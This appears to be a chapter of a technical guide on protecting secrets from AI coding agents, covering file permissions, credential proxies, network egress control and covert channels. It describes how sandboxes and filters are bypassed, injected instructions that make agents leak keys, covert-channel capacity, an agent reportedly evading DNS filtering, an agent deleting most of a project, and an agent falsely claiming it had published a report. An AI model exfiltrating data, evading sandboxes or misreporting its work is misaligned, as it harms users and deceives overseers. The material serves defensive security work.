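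She could also combine the actions by removing the name, checking saved documentation first, and sending the shortened query to a live search only if that fails. The search company would then learn at most that somebody at the shop has a particular payment error. Replacing the real order in the test data with an invented one would be simpler still, because the error message would then contain no customer's name for the agent to paste.

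## Keeping secrets out of a run's reach

Checks on outgoing requests can miss a secret, but an agent cannot send an API key it has never read. A developer can block a run from opening certain files, which is quick to set up but leaves gaps. Keeping the secret out of the run's environment altogether takes more preparation but protects better.

### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses and dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any impact. Among the 207 reports in the first two groups, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% involved deletions and 17% involved leaked secrets, such as API keys and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

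The 17% does not estimate how often agents leak secrets. Most of the reports (205) are issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, which people file when they notice something wrong. They notice a missing folder quickly, but a leaked key leaves its file unchanged. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had noticed the harm, 8% of users never had. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved credentials sent out silently. The collection therefore probably misses many leaks from ordinary use, although the researchers' demonstrations raise the share of leaks within it. It also does not count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

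The reports are more useful as evidence of why safeguards fail. In 77 of them, policies on the harness's built-in tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent blocked from reading a file with the file tool could open it through the shell. In 52, a filter judged a shell command by its text and missed what the command would do. Telling the agent to leave a file alone is also unreliable. In 38 reports the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the harness dropped the instruction from the model's context when it shortened a long session.

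### Questions at the moment of access

YoloFS can stage a write but cannot undo a read, so it checks permission before serving a file. Zhong and colleagues call their method progressive permission because the user starts with a few broad rules and refines them as the agent works.

Each rule attaches one of five states to a path. The two versions of the paper share four of the states and differ in the fifth:

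| State | What the run can do | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read and change the file | Both |
| Read-only | Read the file but not change it | Both |
| Deny | See the name in a folder listing but not open the file | Both |
| Ask | Wait for the user's decision | Both |
| Hidden | Nothing, since the path appears not to exist | Earlier |
| Write-ask | Read freely, but wait for a decision before changing the file | Later |

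In Zhong and colleagues' earlier version, YoloFS finds a file's state by following its path down from the filesystem root and replacing the current state whenever it meets a more specific rule. If the root is set to "ask", the shop's project folder to "allow" and the settings file to "deny", YoloFS starts with "ask", changes to "allow" at the folder and ends with "deny" at the file. A deeper rule can also loosen a broader one, for example by allowing one harmless file in a denied folder. However, the search stops at "hidden", so deeper rules cannot override it. The later version describes the same principle as each path inheriting the rule of its nearest ancestor.

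If the result is "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. She can decide about this access only or add a rule for future ones. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. The agent cannot answer for her or edit the rules. A changed rule applies from the next access. Common Linux mechanisms are less flexible. For example, Landlock lets a running program give up permissions but not regain them, so loosening a rule means restarting the program.

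Rules on paths also apply to every program that runs inside YoloFS, so reads through the shell face the same limits as reads through the file tool. They make the questions put to the user easier to understand, too. A user may not know what a long shell command will do, but she can usually judge whether a build script should be reading her SSH key.

YoloFS would still expose the API key in the payment-test run by default, because it lets the agent read the project without asking. The developer would have to deny access to the settings file herself. The payment test would then fail for a new reason, since the rule applies to every program in the run, including the test that needs the key.

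To measure how often YoloFS interrupts users, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 routine tasks. Each task was a single operation, such as reading or moving a file, inside or outside the project.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

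YoloFS never prompted the user about files inside the project and prompted an average of 0.9 times per task about files outside it. Codex prompted equally rarely overall because it works in a sandbox and prompts only when a command has to run outside the sandbox.

In these tests, a script played the user and always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again". The results therefore show that YoloFS interrupts people less than most alternatives, but not that people would refuse the right reads. They also provide little evidence about long sessions, in which the number of questions per operation should fall as rules accumulate.

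### Where rules against reading leave gaps

The problem with the payment test, where one program needs a file that the agent should not see, also arises in research software. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent working on a fluid simulation program. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to open these files to build the program, but their contents must not reach the agent, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model provider.

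Roy listed 15 ways the contents could reach the agent and compared them with two safeguards in the harness. Its permission rules match command text and file paths, and its sandbox restricts which paths shell commands can access.

| Safeguards that cover the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The permission rules miss many routes because a command can reach a protected file without naming it, or without using a program on the list. The five routes that neither safeguard covers all go through software that the agent may legitimately use or trigger, such as the build system or the version-control tool. Even if the developer deletes the payment key from the settings file, the project's version-control history may still contain it.

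The count comes from one author's analysis of one installation. Roy tried only two of the routes, and the harness blocked both. The other 13 classifications are based on the harness's rules, the vendor's documentation and Roy's reasoning. They identify routes to check but don't show how often an agent would use them.

Roy also recorded how one list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in four revisions over five weeks. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none but still had to repair gaps in the list, which blocked 15 commands for a protected folder but not for a protected file. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected items, which prevents that kind of inconsistency but does not close the five uncovered routes.

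To protect the file, a control would have to limit the compiler's output as well as identify which program is reading the file. Roy discusses ActPlane, a 2026 system that can apply rules according to which process started which. When the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. Exempting the compiler lets the build succeed, but the agent can then start the compiler itself and read what it prints.

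Hickey (2026) found the reverse of the shell gap in *SaltBench*, a benchmark that tests coding agents in a restricted environment where they must not read reference solutions or credentials. The sandbox blocked such reads by the shell and the programs it started, but not by the harness's own file tool, which ran outside the sandbox. A test before the experiments missed this because it made all its reads from inside the sandbox.

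Hickey then planted a canary, a harmless and easily recognised piece of text, in a protected file. The agent could read it and repeat it in its final message. After Hickey derived rules for the file tool from the sandbox's list of paths, the agent reported that it could not read the file. There is no sign that the gap had caused a leak. In the 278 recorded episodes of one part of the benchmark, no agent had tried to open a protected path with the file tool, so the agents' behaviour, rather than the sandbox, had prevented a leak there.

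A developer can run the same check with her own canary. She should try to read it through every tool the agent has, including the file tool, the shell and any connected servers. The check also applies to YoloFS, because Zhong and colleagues connect it to a harness through a hook that runs the agent's commands inside YoloFS, and a file tool that ran outside would bypass the rules.

Roy's alternative is to move the protected files to a second user account that the agent cannot enter. The agent asks that account to run the build and receives a filtered reply. In the payment-test run, the second account would hold the key and run the test. A reply of only "pass" or "fail" would give the agent little idea what to repair, but the full error message would again reveal the customer's name. This arrangement suits files that rarely change and programs whose output is easy to filter.

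### Adding the key outside the sandbox

Keys are easier to separate from a run than source files, because a program usually needs a key only to attach it to a request. But according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks still come with instructions to store API keys unencrypted in environment variables, which are named settings that programs receive when they start. The agent can usually read these settings as easily as its tools can.

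A credential proxy holds the key outside the sandbox instead. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the documentation for the container company's agent sandboxes, describes how this works:

1. The user stores the key on her own machine, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. Inside the sandbox, programs see only a placeholder.
3. When a program sends a web request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks whether the destination is one for which it has a key.
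4. If so, the proxy writes the real key into the request's authentication header and forwards the request.

The agent can therefore use the service without the key entering its context, its notes or its messages to the model provider. If the developer discards the run, she has no exposed key to replace.

She has to take the key out of the project first. Docker normally shares the working folder with the sandbox, so a key in the settings file would enter with the source code. Protecting another copy of the key with a proxy would not prevent this. The settings file should contain a placeholder, and the payment test should send its requests through the proxy.

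Some software also expects the key in a particular format or puts it in the body of a request. For these cases, Docker has an experimental option in which the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to a chosen host. The hosts need to be chosen carefully, because if one stores or returns text that the agent sends, the agent might be able to read the real key there.

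Docker also describes cases in which the real token enters the sandbox. A configuration can set the proxy to pass a sign-in token through unchanged. Some third-party agents need to sign in from inside the sandbox, which leaves the token there. Stored service keys are available to all sandboxes unless the user limits them to one.

Other products use similar designs. LangChain's *sandbox auth proxy* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds authentication headers to matching requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) presents a security architecture for healthcare that puts the proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An audit of the agents had found credentials in shell start-up files, project files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. With the proxy, the agent's container no longer needs any of these credentials.

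*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small practical test of the idea. A program in a sandbox successfully made an authenticated request to GitHub without supplying a credential. Searches of 20 environment variables and 12 common storage locations found no key, and all 16 checks had the expected result. This is good evidence that the arrangement works in ordinary use, but the test covers one system, and a search of known locations cannot rule out a copy elsewhere.

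### Secrets for set-up, and keys that expire

Some secrets are needed only before the agent starts. For instance, a set-up program may need a password to download the company's private packages, while the agent needs only the packages. When Docker creates a sandbox from a template stored in a registry, it can use the registry password on the user's machine without making it available inside the sandbox.

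If a set-up script runs inside the sandbox, someone has to remove the password, and any copies in configuration files, logs or download caches, before the agent starts. This method does not suit the payment key, since the agent needs it to run the payment test after each change.

When a run must hold a credential, a short-lived token with narrow permissions limits the damage from a leak. Suppose the payment provider can issue a token that expires after an hour and permits only test payments. Anyone who obtains it can do little with it, and only until it expires. Unlike key rotation, expiry works even if nobody notices the exposure. But expiry offers no protection during that hour, and an automated attacker may need only a few seconds.

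Docker can fetch a key from a password manager and keep it for 55 minutes by default, or fetch it again for every use. A shorter interval lets its proxy pick up a replaced key sooner, but it does not make the key expire, so a key that someone had copied elsewhere would work until the service cancelled it.

Permissions are also easy to leave too wide. LangChain lets a sandbox either inherit the delegatable permissions of the person who created it or receive an explicit list. Inheriting is convenient, but an agent fixing one test rarely needs all of its developer's permissions. In the payment-test run, the best key is probably the provider's test key, which cannot move real money, so an accidental disclosure would be much less serious.

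### When the agent needs the data itself

A placeholder is enough for an API key because the agent doesn't have to understand the key. But the agent may need to know an invoice's amount and due date to decide what to do, so Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw gives it a short summary along with the document's reference number.

Suppose an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments. The agent receives a reference number for the invoice and a summary listing the supplier, amount and due date. It proposes sending the document with that reference number to a named recipient. A policy check approves this exact request, and a separate executor retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses to send the invoice. Each reference number also has its own limits, including who may use it, in which session, for which destinations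 and until when.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on 496 attacks from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks between cooperating agents. Protected information leaked in 94% of cases without a defence and in 3.2% with SecureClaw. Of the 16 remaining leaks, 15 were in the agent's final answer. These tests counted leaks through final answers, shared memory and messages between agents, so they do not show how much an outside search company would learn.

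A smaller test compared the parts of the system on 24 attacked tasks. When the agent received reference numbers instead of the raw data, nothing leaked through messages or memory, even with the checks on outgoing actions switched off. When the researchers kept those checks but gave the agent the raw data, five tasks leaked through messages and two through memory. The sample is small, but the result supports withholding the data as well as checking what the agent does.

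With this protection, the agent completed 61% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, down from 70%. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models might work better from summaries. Leakage rose when Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss some sensitive fields, but marking too many fields did little harm within the range they tested, so it is safer to mark a doubtful field as protected.

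### What an agent can do with a key it cannot see

A credential proxy hides the key from the agent but still lets the agent use it. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains that an agent with a proxied GitHub token can open pull requests, comment on them and use GitHub's API as it would from the user's own machine. An agent misled by a prompt injection could publish a customer's name in a public comment without seeing the token.

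The payment key carries similar risks. If it permits refunds, the agent can request one through the proxy, and rejecting the run afterwards would restore the source files but not recover the money. If the key permits customer lookups, the agent can also fetch names and addresses, which then become part of the run's data even though the proxy keeps the key itself hidden.

Docker's support for SSH keys follows the same pattern. The private key stays on the developer's machine, but programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with it, which lets them log in to other computers as the developer wherever the sandbox's network rules allow. They can no longer do this once she closes the connection, whereas a stolen copy of the key would work until she replaced it everywhere.

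The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits the number, destination and size of an agent's requests. This makes it harder to copy a whole database, but a single customer's name would still fit into a very small request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further by replacing general access with permission for specific actions. The agent can ask a trusted program to carry out a particular kind of request, but it cannot use the permission elsewhere or reuse an old request. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, so there is little evidence yet of how well such narrow permissions work in practice.

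For the payment test, the proxy could permit test charges but refuse refunds and customer lookups. Somebody would have to write those rules and update them when the tests changed. A test key that the payment provider restricts would need less maintenance, because the provider would enforce the limits.

### Interruptions and blocked work

In 80 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of questions in a session. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, the question did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A system that asks about every file would therefore offer little protection after the first hour.

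Strict rules can have the same result. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, many harnesses offer to rerun the command without it, and repeated offers lead some users to switch the sandbox off. One user disabled protection against deletions so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Roy's records give some idea of how much refusals disrupt everyday work. Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 of the agent's commands, or about nine a week. In 54 cases it refused a whole chain of commands because one of them broke a rule, so harmless work failed as well. Roy classed only four refusals as attempts to reach protected files, though the sorting method may have missed some. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on those files. Most of the disruption came from other rules, such as those on deletions, which suggests that a short list of protected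 files need not be very disruptive.

Most of the effort in using a credential proxy comes at the start, when the user approves a service and its destinations. The agent can then work without asking again. But if a third-party configuration runs unattended with no recorded approval, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential, so an overnight job may fail. That is the right default, because a leaked key can't be recalled, whereas the user can rerun the job.

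For the payment-test run, the developer should replace the live key with a test key, keep it out of the project and have a proxy add it to requests. She should deny access to the folders where she stores other credentials, and limit permission prompts to files outside the project that she had not expected the agent to need. These measures would take her perhaps an hour to set up and cause few interruptions afterwards. They would not protect the customer's name, because it appears in the error message that the agent has to read to repair the test.

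## Controlling network requests and side channels

The payment agent has to read the customer's name, so the remaining task is to keep the name from leaving the machine. Egress control limits where any program in the sandbox can send data, including a test script that contacts a server on its own. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists egress control as one of three controls that NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers mandatory for coding agents. The team wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the harness cannot control the processes that a command creates.

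### From no network to individual web requests

The strictest setting gives the sandbox no network. An agent can still use a hosted model if its requests to the model take a separate route. For example, *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in containers with no route to the internet and connected each agent to its model through a local relay. Working without a network suits tasks whose material is already on the machine. In the payment-test run, it would prevent the package download and any contact between the test and the payment provider.

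Most developers need something looser, usually default refusal with an allowlist. How much an allowlist achieves depends on how precisely the sandbox can describe a destination:

| What the control checks | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Numerical address and port | Different services behind the same address |
| Host name | Different accounts, pages and uploads at one service |
| Host name, method and path | A harmless message and one that contains a secret |

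A firewall can check addresses and ports (numbers that indicate which service on a machine a connection is for). To check methods and paths, the sandbox needs a proxy that can read the requests. None of these controls examines the text of a search, so if the developer allows requests to the search company, the query with the customer's name goes through.

### How Sandlock checks a connection

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a Linux sandbox that supports all of these checks. It handles a rule about a particular host as follows:

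1. Before the program starts, Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once and fixes the resulting addresses for the whole run.
2. When the program tries to open a connection, the operating system's kernel pauses the attempt and notifies a supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor copies the destination and compares the copy with the list of permitted addresses.
4. If the destination is on the list, the supervisor opens the connection on the program's behalf, using its own copy of the address.

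The copy prevents another part of the program from replacing the address after the supervisor approves it but before the connection is made. Fixing the addresses at the start prevents DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a permitted name points it at a different machine during the run. However, it also means that Sandlock can't accept a wildcard, such as every host under one domain, and that a long run may lose access to a service that changes its address.

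To enforce rules about methods and paths, Sandlock redirects web requests to a local proxy that reads their headers. A developer could use this to permit downloads from a package registry but refuse uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, however, and the proxy can read it only if the program accepts certificates issued by the sandbox. The proxy then decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. This inspection is off by default, and without it only the address check applies to encrypted traffic. Inspection also exposes the plain text of every request to the proxy, including any passwords.

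Wang and Zheng consider an allowlist of addresses and ports necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker's service may share an address with a permitted one. Checking the host, method and path as well reduces this risk. But an attacker can still receive data through a permitted service that lets the public open accounts, such as a code host or a file store, because the service accepts data for the attacker's account as well as the developer's. A path rule helps only if the account name is part of the URL.

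The checks add little delay. In a test with small messages, they raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, while a call to a hosted model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. All ten trials of the sandbox's rules had the expected result, including one connection to a permitted host and one to an unlisted host. This is evidence that the rules work in ordinary use, but ten trials can't show whether they would stop a determined attacker.

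Sandlock can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow often don't need it, so the application running the agent can withdraw it when the tests start. The payment test would need an exception if it contacts the provider. Withdrawing access works whatever a program is called. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the names of forbidden programs, since hostile code can rename a program or include its own version.

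Sandlock stages file changes but not network traffic. Wang and Zheng suggest holding web requests in the proxy until commit. Like Cordon's outbox, this would work for messages but not for searches.

### Restricting name lookups

Name lookups need their own control because they happen before the connection that the sandbox checks. Sandlock uses fixed addresses for permitted names, so a program does not need to look those names up during the run. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes another method, in which the sandbox's internal resolver applies the network policy to each lookup.

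NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated trusted resolvers, which stops a program from sending lookups directly to an attacker's server. But an ordinary resolver may still forward the requested name to that server, so the resolver has to refuse names that are not on the allowlist before it forwards anything.

The sandbox should check connections as well as filter name lookups, because a program that already has a numerical address doesn't need to look up a name. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past name-lookup filtering and reached an outside service.

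### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Docker Sandboxes

Whether a developer gets any of this protection without asking for it depends on the product:

| Product | Default for commands | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The sandbox is off until the user enables it | Which domains sandboxed commands may reach |
| Codex on the user's machine | No network in the default sandbox mode | Network access, with or without a proxy that applies rules for each domain |
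| Docker Sandboxes | Only destinations that a policy rule permits, starting with a default set of domains | The policy rules |

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and every process they start. Traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic says this proxy prompts the user to refuse each new domain, allow it once or allow it permanently. According to an older version of the documentation, the proxy restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. Users can replace it with a proxy that applies their own rules.

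NVIDIA's team would object to the permanent option. It wants fresh approval each time a program tries to cross the boundary, because an attacker could exploit an approval given for a legitimate purpose. That is sensible for an unfamiliar host, but it would prompt developers too often for a package registry they use every day. NVIDIA's solution is to settle a short allowlist in advance and let the company maintain a list of forbidden hosts that individual users can't override.

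Codex has the strictest default of the three, but turning on its network access does not also turn on the proxy. OpenAI documents the domain rules as a separate feature, so a developer who changes only the network setting gives commands open network access. In the cloud version, the user sets internet access for each environment, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional allowlist of domains and request methods. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

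Docker covers more kinds of traffic. All ordinary connections pass through a proxy on the user's machine. Docker blocks UDP, which many DNS lookups and internet calls use, and ICMP, which network tools such as ping rely on. Programs in a local sandbox can still send data out by writing text to the user's clipboard. They can't read what is already there, but the user may later paste the text somewhere without noticing where it came from.

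An environment called a sandbox may have none of these limits. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, gives each sandbox outbound internet access unless the developer restricts it.

### Rules that cover only one tool

Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, restrict network access for the whole run or only for certain tools. They replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, so the results did not depend on a model's behavior. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the host before contacting it, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents.

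They then let the same real model control each agent. The model reached the host in all five runs with Codex, in one of five with Gemini CLI and in none with Claude Code, where it never tried. Codex has no built-in fetch tool, which may be why the model used the shell. The Claude Code result is no evidence of a barrier, since the scripted shell command had got through.

Codex's documented default should block such a request. The finding is therefore most relevant to sessions where the user has turned off the sandbox or given commands network access. Li, Huang and colleagues recommend a policy on the process, applied when it opens a connection, so that the same rule covers the fetch tool and the shell.

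### Red Hat's test of two kinds of sandbox

An egress proxy is only as reliable as the system it runs on. In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, a benchmark that compared a network filter with a virtual machine. It set up the same coding agent, with the same model, in three ways:

- The first arrangement used a small virtual machine with its own kernel and no filter on outgoing traffic.
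- Another used OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, in an ordinary container that shared the host's kernel. OpenShell's proxy permitted traffic only to the server that ran the model.
- The last placed OpenShell inside the virtual machine.

One attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which can include API keys, to a server that recorded what it received. Red Hat had written a prompt injection to do this but ran the resulting command directly, assuming that a model might obey the injection. The other attack used a known flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program in one container alter cached file contents shared with other containers. To see whether the change had spread, Red Hat started a fresh container from the same image and checked a marker file.

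| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering data shared between containers | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The virtual machine let the secrets out because it treated the request as normal traffic. OpenShell could not stop the kernel attack because its protections depend on the kernel working correctly. This also matters for leakage because the filter shares a kernel with the programs it restricts. Red Hat points out that a well-aimed kernel attack might alter the filter, although the benchmark did not test this.

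The test clearly shows that the two protections serve different purposes, but it was easy for the filter. Red Hat, which sells the virtual-machine product, chose one attack for each protection, and the proxy permitted only one destination. A working agent that needs a registry, a code host and a search engine would give an attacker more places to send data, and the benchmark did not test a leak through a permitted service.

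### When the harness sends the request

Cutting off the sandbox's network can also fail to prevent leaks because some requests are sent from outside the sandbox. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report from a sandbox with no network. A mediator in the harness, running outside the sandbox, sent approved requests for the agent. An attacker planted an instruction in a file the agent would read, telling it to send a secret to the same approved service. The mediator delivered the secret because the destination was on its approved list.

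The researchers compared five arrangements on a small set of tasks and a larger one. The guard in the table checks each tool call before it runs. A harmful outcome means a secret reached a receiving server, the agent contacted a forbidden server, or a protected file changed. They judged this from the data the servers received and the files themselves, not from the controls' own logs.

| Arrangement | Harmful outcomes, small set | Harmless runs completed, small set | Harmful outcomes, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
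|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check on content | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented every harmful outcome but also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator allowed legitimate uploads again but also let some secrets out. The content check blocked any message that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. It missed leaks in two runs of one attack, in which the agent sent the secret value without the name that preceded it on the line. In a separate test, the check also missed secrets that the agent had encoded.

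Singh and Srinivasa then tried approving messages by their exact content. Their strictest rule permitted only four fixed texts. It blocked both attacks, but it also refused both harmless uploads because the agent had written a line break as two ordinary characters. A version that recognised several ways of writing a line break delivered the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks. After each refusal under the strict rule, the agent claimed it had published the report, so developers should check such claims against the mediator's records.

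In the study, the researchers repeatedly ran a few tasks with a single local model. The percentages would not apply to other agents, but one counterexample is enough to show that approving a destination does not make a message safe. Approving exact texts works for a status report with a fixed format, but it is harder for web searches because the agent words each query differently.

Commercial products have similar routes around their sandboxes. Anthropic notes that the sandbox for individual commands does not cover Claude Code's built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). To cover them, the user has to run the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, some local MCP servers run on the user's machine, outside the virtual machine.

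In the payment-test run, the web search is the most important of these routes. A search tool usually belongs to the harness or the model provider, so the agent can still send the customer's name to a search company after the developer turns off the network for every shell command. She needs to list the tools that run outside the sandbox and decide what each one may send.

### Leaks through timing, size and choice

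Even if programs can reach only permitted hosts and a filter removes every secret from the text of their requests, an observer may still learn something from when a request arrives, how large it is or which host receives it. Such leakage is a side channel. It becomes a covert channel if the sender uses it on purpose, as an agent might after a prompt injection.

If the payment agent chose which of two public documentation pages to request based on the kind of key it had found, it would accidentally create a side channel, even if both requests passed every filter.

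The amount that a covert channel can carry depends on how many different requests the observer can distinguish. If there are *M* possibilities and the sender makes *r* requests a second, a secret of *n* bits takes at least:

*t* = *n* / (*r* log₂ *M*) seconds

With two possibilities, such as a choice between two permitted hosts, each request carries one bit. Two requests a second then carry a 256-bit key in 256 ÷ 2 = 128 seconds. More possibilities shorten the time, and fewer requests lengthen it:

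| Distinguishable requests | Bits per request | Time at two requests a second | Time at one request a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 seconds | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| 16 | 4 | 32 seconds | 64 minutes |
| 256 | 8 | 16 seconds | 32 minutes |

Each host the developer adds to an allowlist lets the choice of host reveal more, even if every message has the same content. Doubling the number of hosts adds only one bit per request. An observer also has to see the traffic to all the hosts, as a network operator might. An observer at a single host sees only the requests sent there, but can still learn from their timing and from periods when none arrive.

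An agent can also leak information through its choice of what to download. If a registry has a million packages, each download can carry almost 20 bits, because the agent could ask for any of them. Limiting the run to the packages that the project already lists reduces this sharply, but also prevents the agent from trying a new library.

In practice, observers misread some signals because delays vary and other traffic interferes. This noise reduces the channel's capacity but rarely eliminates it. If the observer misreads 10% of one-bit signals at random, each signal can still carry about 0.53 bits once the sender adds enough redundancy to correct the errors. Sending the 256-bit key then takes at least four minutes at two requests a second.

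These are upper limits that assume a capable sender and an observer who knows the code. They don't measure how often an agent would attempt such a transfer. Slowness is still a weak defence for small secrets, because a single request can reveal one bit, such as whether the key is live.

Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude side channels from Sandlock's scope. That is reasonable for a sandbox that has to run ordinary build tools quickly, but developers can't rely on an allowlist to protect against side channels.

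### What logs, networks and shared caches reveal

In the experiments with hidden sensitive topics, Mohammadi and colleagues also measured what observers other than the search provider could infer. They used the same 30 tasks and combined the results for all twelve policies.

| Observer | What it could see | Topics identified |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, for comparison | The full request | 0.26 |
| Reader of the runtime's log | Tool name, a short summary of each argument, the policy's decision and the approximate duration | 0.24 |
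| Network operator | Host, port, size and timing | 0.04, against 0.033 by chance |

The log was almost as revealing as the requests, even though it kept at most 20 characters of each argument. Twenty characters are often enough to include the name of an illness or a legal problem. Shortening the entries therefore does little to hide the topic from an outside monitoring service that receives the log.

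The network operator did barely better than chance. This is encouraging, but the tasks gave the operator little information. Their host names did not reveal the topic, and the tools were simulated, so the timings varied less than those of real services.

Services often cache recent answers so that they can return them quickly when another customer asks the same question. A customer can send a question to test whether its answer is cached, since a quick reply suggests that somebody has asked it before. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a shared cache on nine tasks. An adversary with hand-made test questions and access to the possible topics identified all nine, but one that had to learn suitable questions from other tasks identified none.

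The zero is weak evidence of safety because each topic appeared in only one task, so the adversary had no other example of the topic to learn from. The perfect score is equally artificial, because a real customer of the same service would not receive a list of answers to try. Together the results suggest that a cache can reveal a topic to someone who already has a good idea of what to look for. The safest remedy is a separate cache for each customer, but this makes the service slower and more expensive because it has to fetch the same answer several times. Mohammadi and colleagues did not measure leaks through queues, competition for resources or used-up request quotas.

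Network traffic can reveal much more in other settings. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, examined encrypted traffic between users and agents that specialise in particular tasks. Without reading the messages, an observer could classify what an agent was doing, identify the agent and infer facts about the user, such as their general type of occupation. For example, someone who regularly uses an agent for diagnosing diseases is probably a doctor.

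The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Mohammadi and colleagues' adversary had to distinguish topics handled by the same agent with the same tools. Different agents probably produce much more distinctive patterns, since they call different tools and return answers of different lengths. The network operator in the payment-test run might therefore recognise that the shop uses a coding agent, and perhaps which one, without learning the customer's name.

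### Rate limits, batching and padding

A developer can reduce these leaks by making requests less frequent, less precisely timed or more alike. Each measure slows the agent or increases its traffic.

A rate limit lowers *r* in the formula. If the sandbox permits one request every 30 seconds, a channel that carries one bit per request takes 128 minutes to leak a 256-bit key. But a build that downloads 200 packages one at a time would take 100 minutes. A developer can avoid some of this delay by installing the packages before the agent sees any secret and applying the limit afterwards.

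A cap on the total number of requests gives a firmer bound than a rate limit because the sender cannot make more requests by waiting. With 20 requests that each carry one bit, a run can disclose at most 20 bits, provided the timing of the requests reveals nothing more. That is far too little to disclose the key, but enough to identify one customer among a million. The cap also has to cover repeated runs, because thirteen runs that disclose 20 bits each could reveal the whole key. A developer who rejects a run and starts again should therefore not automatically get a full new allowance.

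Batching hides the exact time of each request. The proxy collects requests and releases them at fixed intervals, such as every ten seconds, in an order that does not depend on when they arrived. This works well for independent downloads but less well for agents, which often need the response to one request before they can make the next. Each such request would wait five seconds on average, so 40 of them would add more than three minutes. A batch may also contain only one request, and the observer then still learns the ten-second interval in which the agent made it.

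Padding makes messages the same size by adding meaningless data. If every message were padded to 64 kilobytes, its size would reveal nothing, but a 2-kilobyte query would use 32 times as much bandwidth. A compromise is to pad each message to the next of seven sizes: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 kilobytes. The size can then carry at most 2.8 bits, compared with 16 bits if the observer can distinguish every length in bytes. Padding to these sizes at most doubles the traffic for messages larger than 1 kilobyte.

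Padding hides the size of requests from a network operator, but the service that receives them can still read their contents. Reply sizes also reveal information, and the developer can't change them without the service's cooperation or a relay that pads them. A relay that carries all the traffic also hides the choice of host from the local network operator, though the relay's operator can see every destination.

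The most complete measure is to send messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, using dummies when the agent has nothing to ask. An observer on the network then couldn't tell a busy agent from an idle one. A developer can arrange this between her own sandbox and relay. It works badly with outside services, which may charge for dummy requests or count them against a quota. A dummy search also has to look plausible to the company that receives it.

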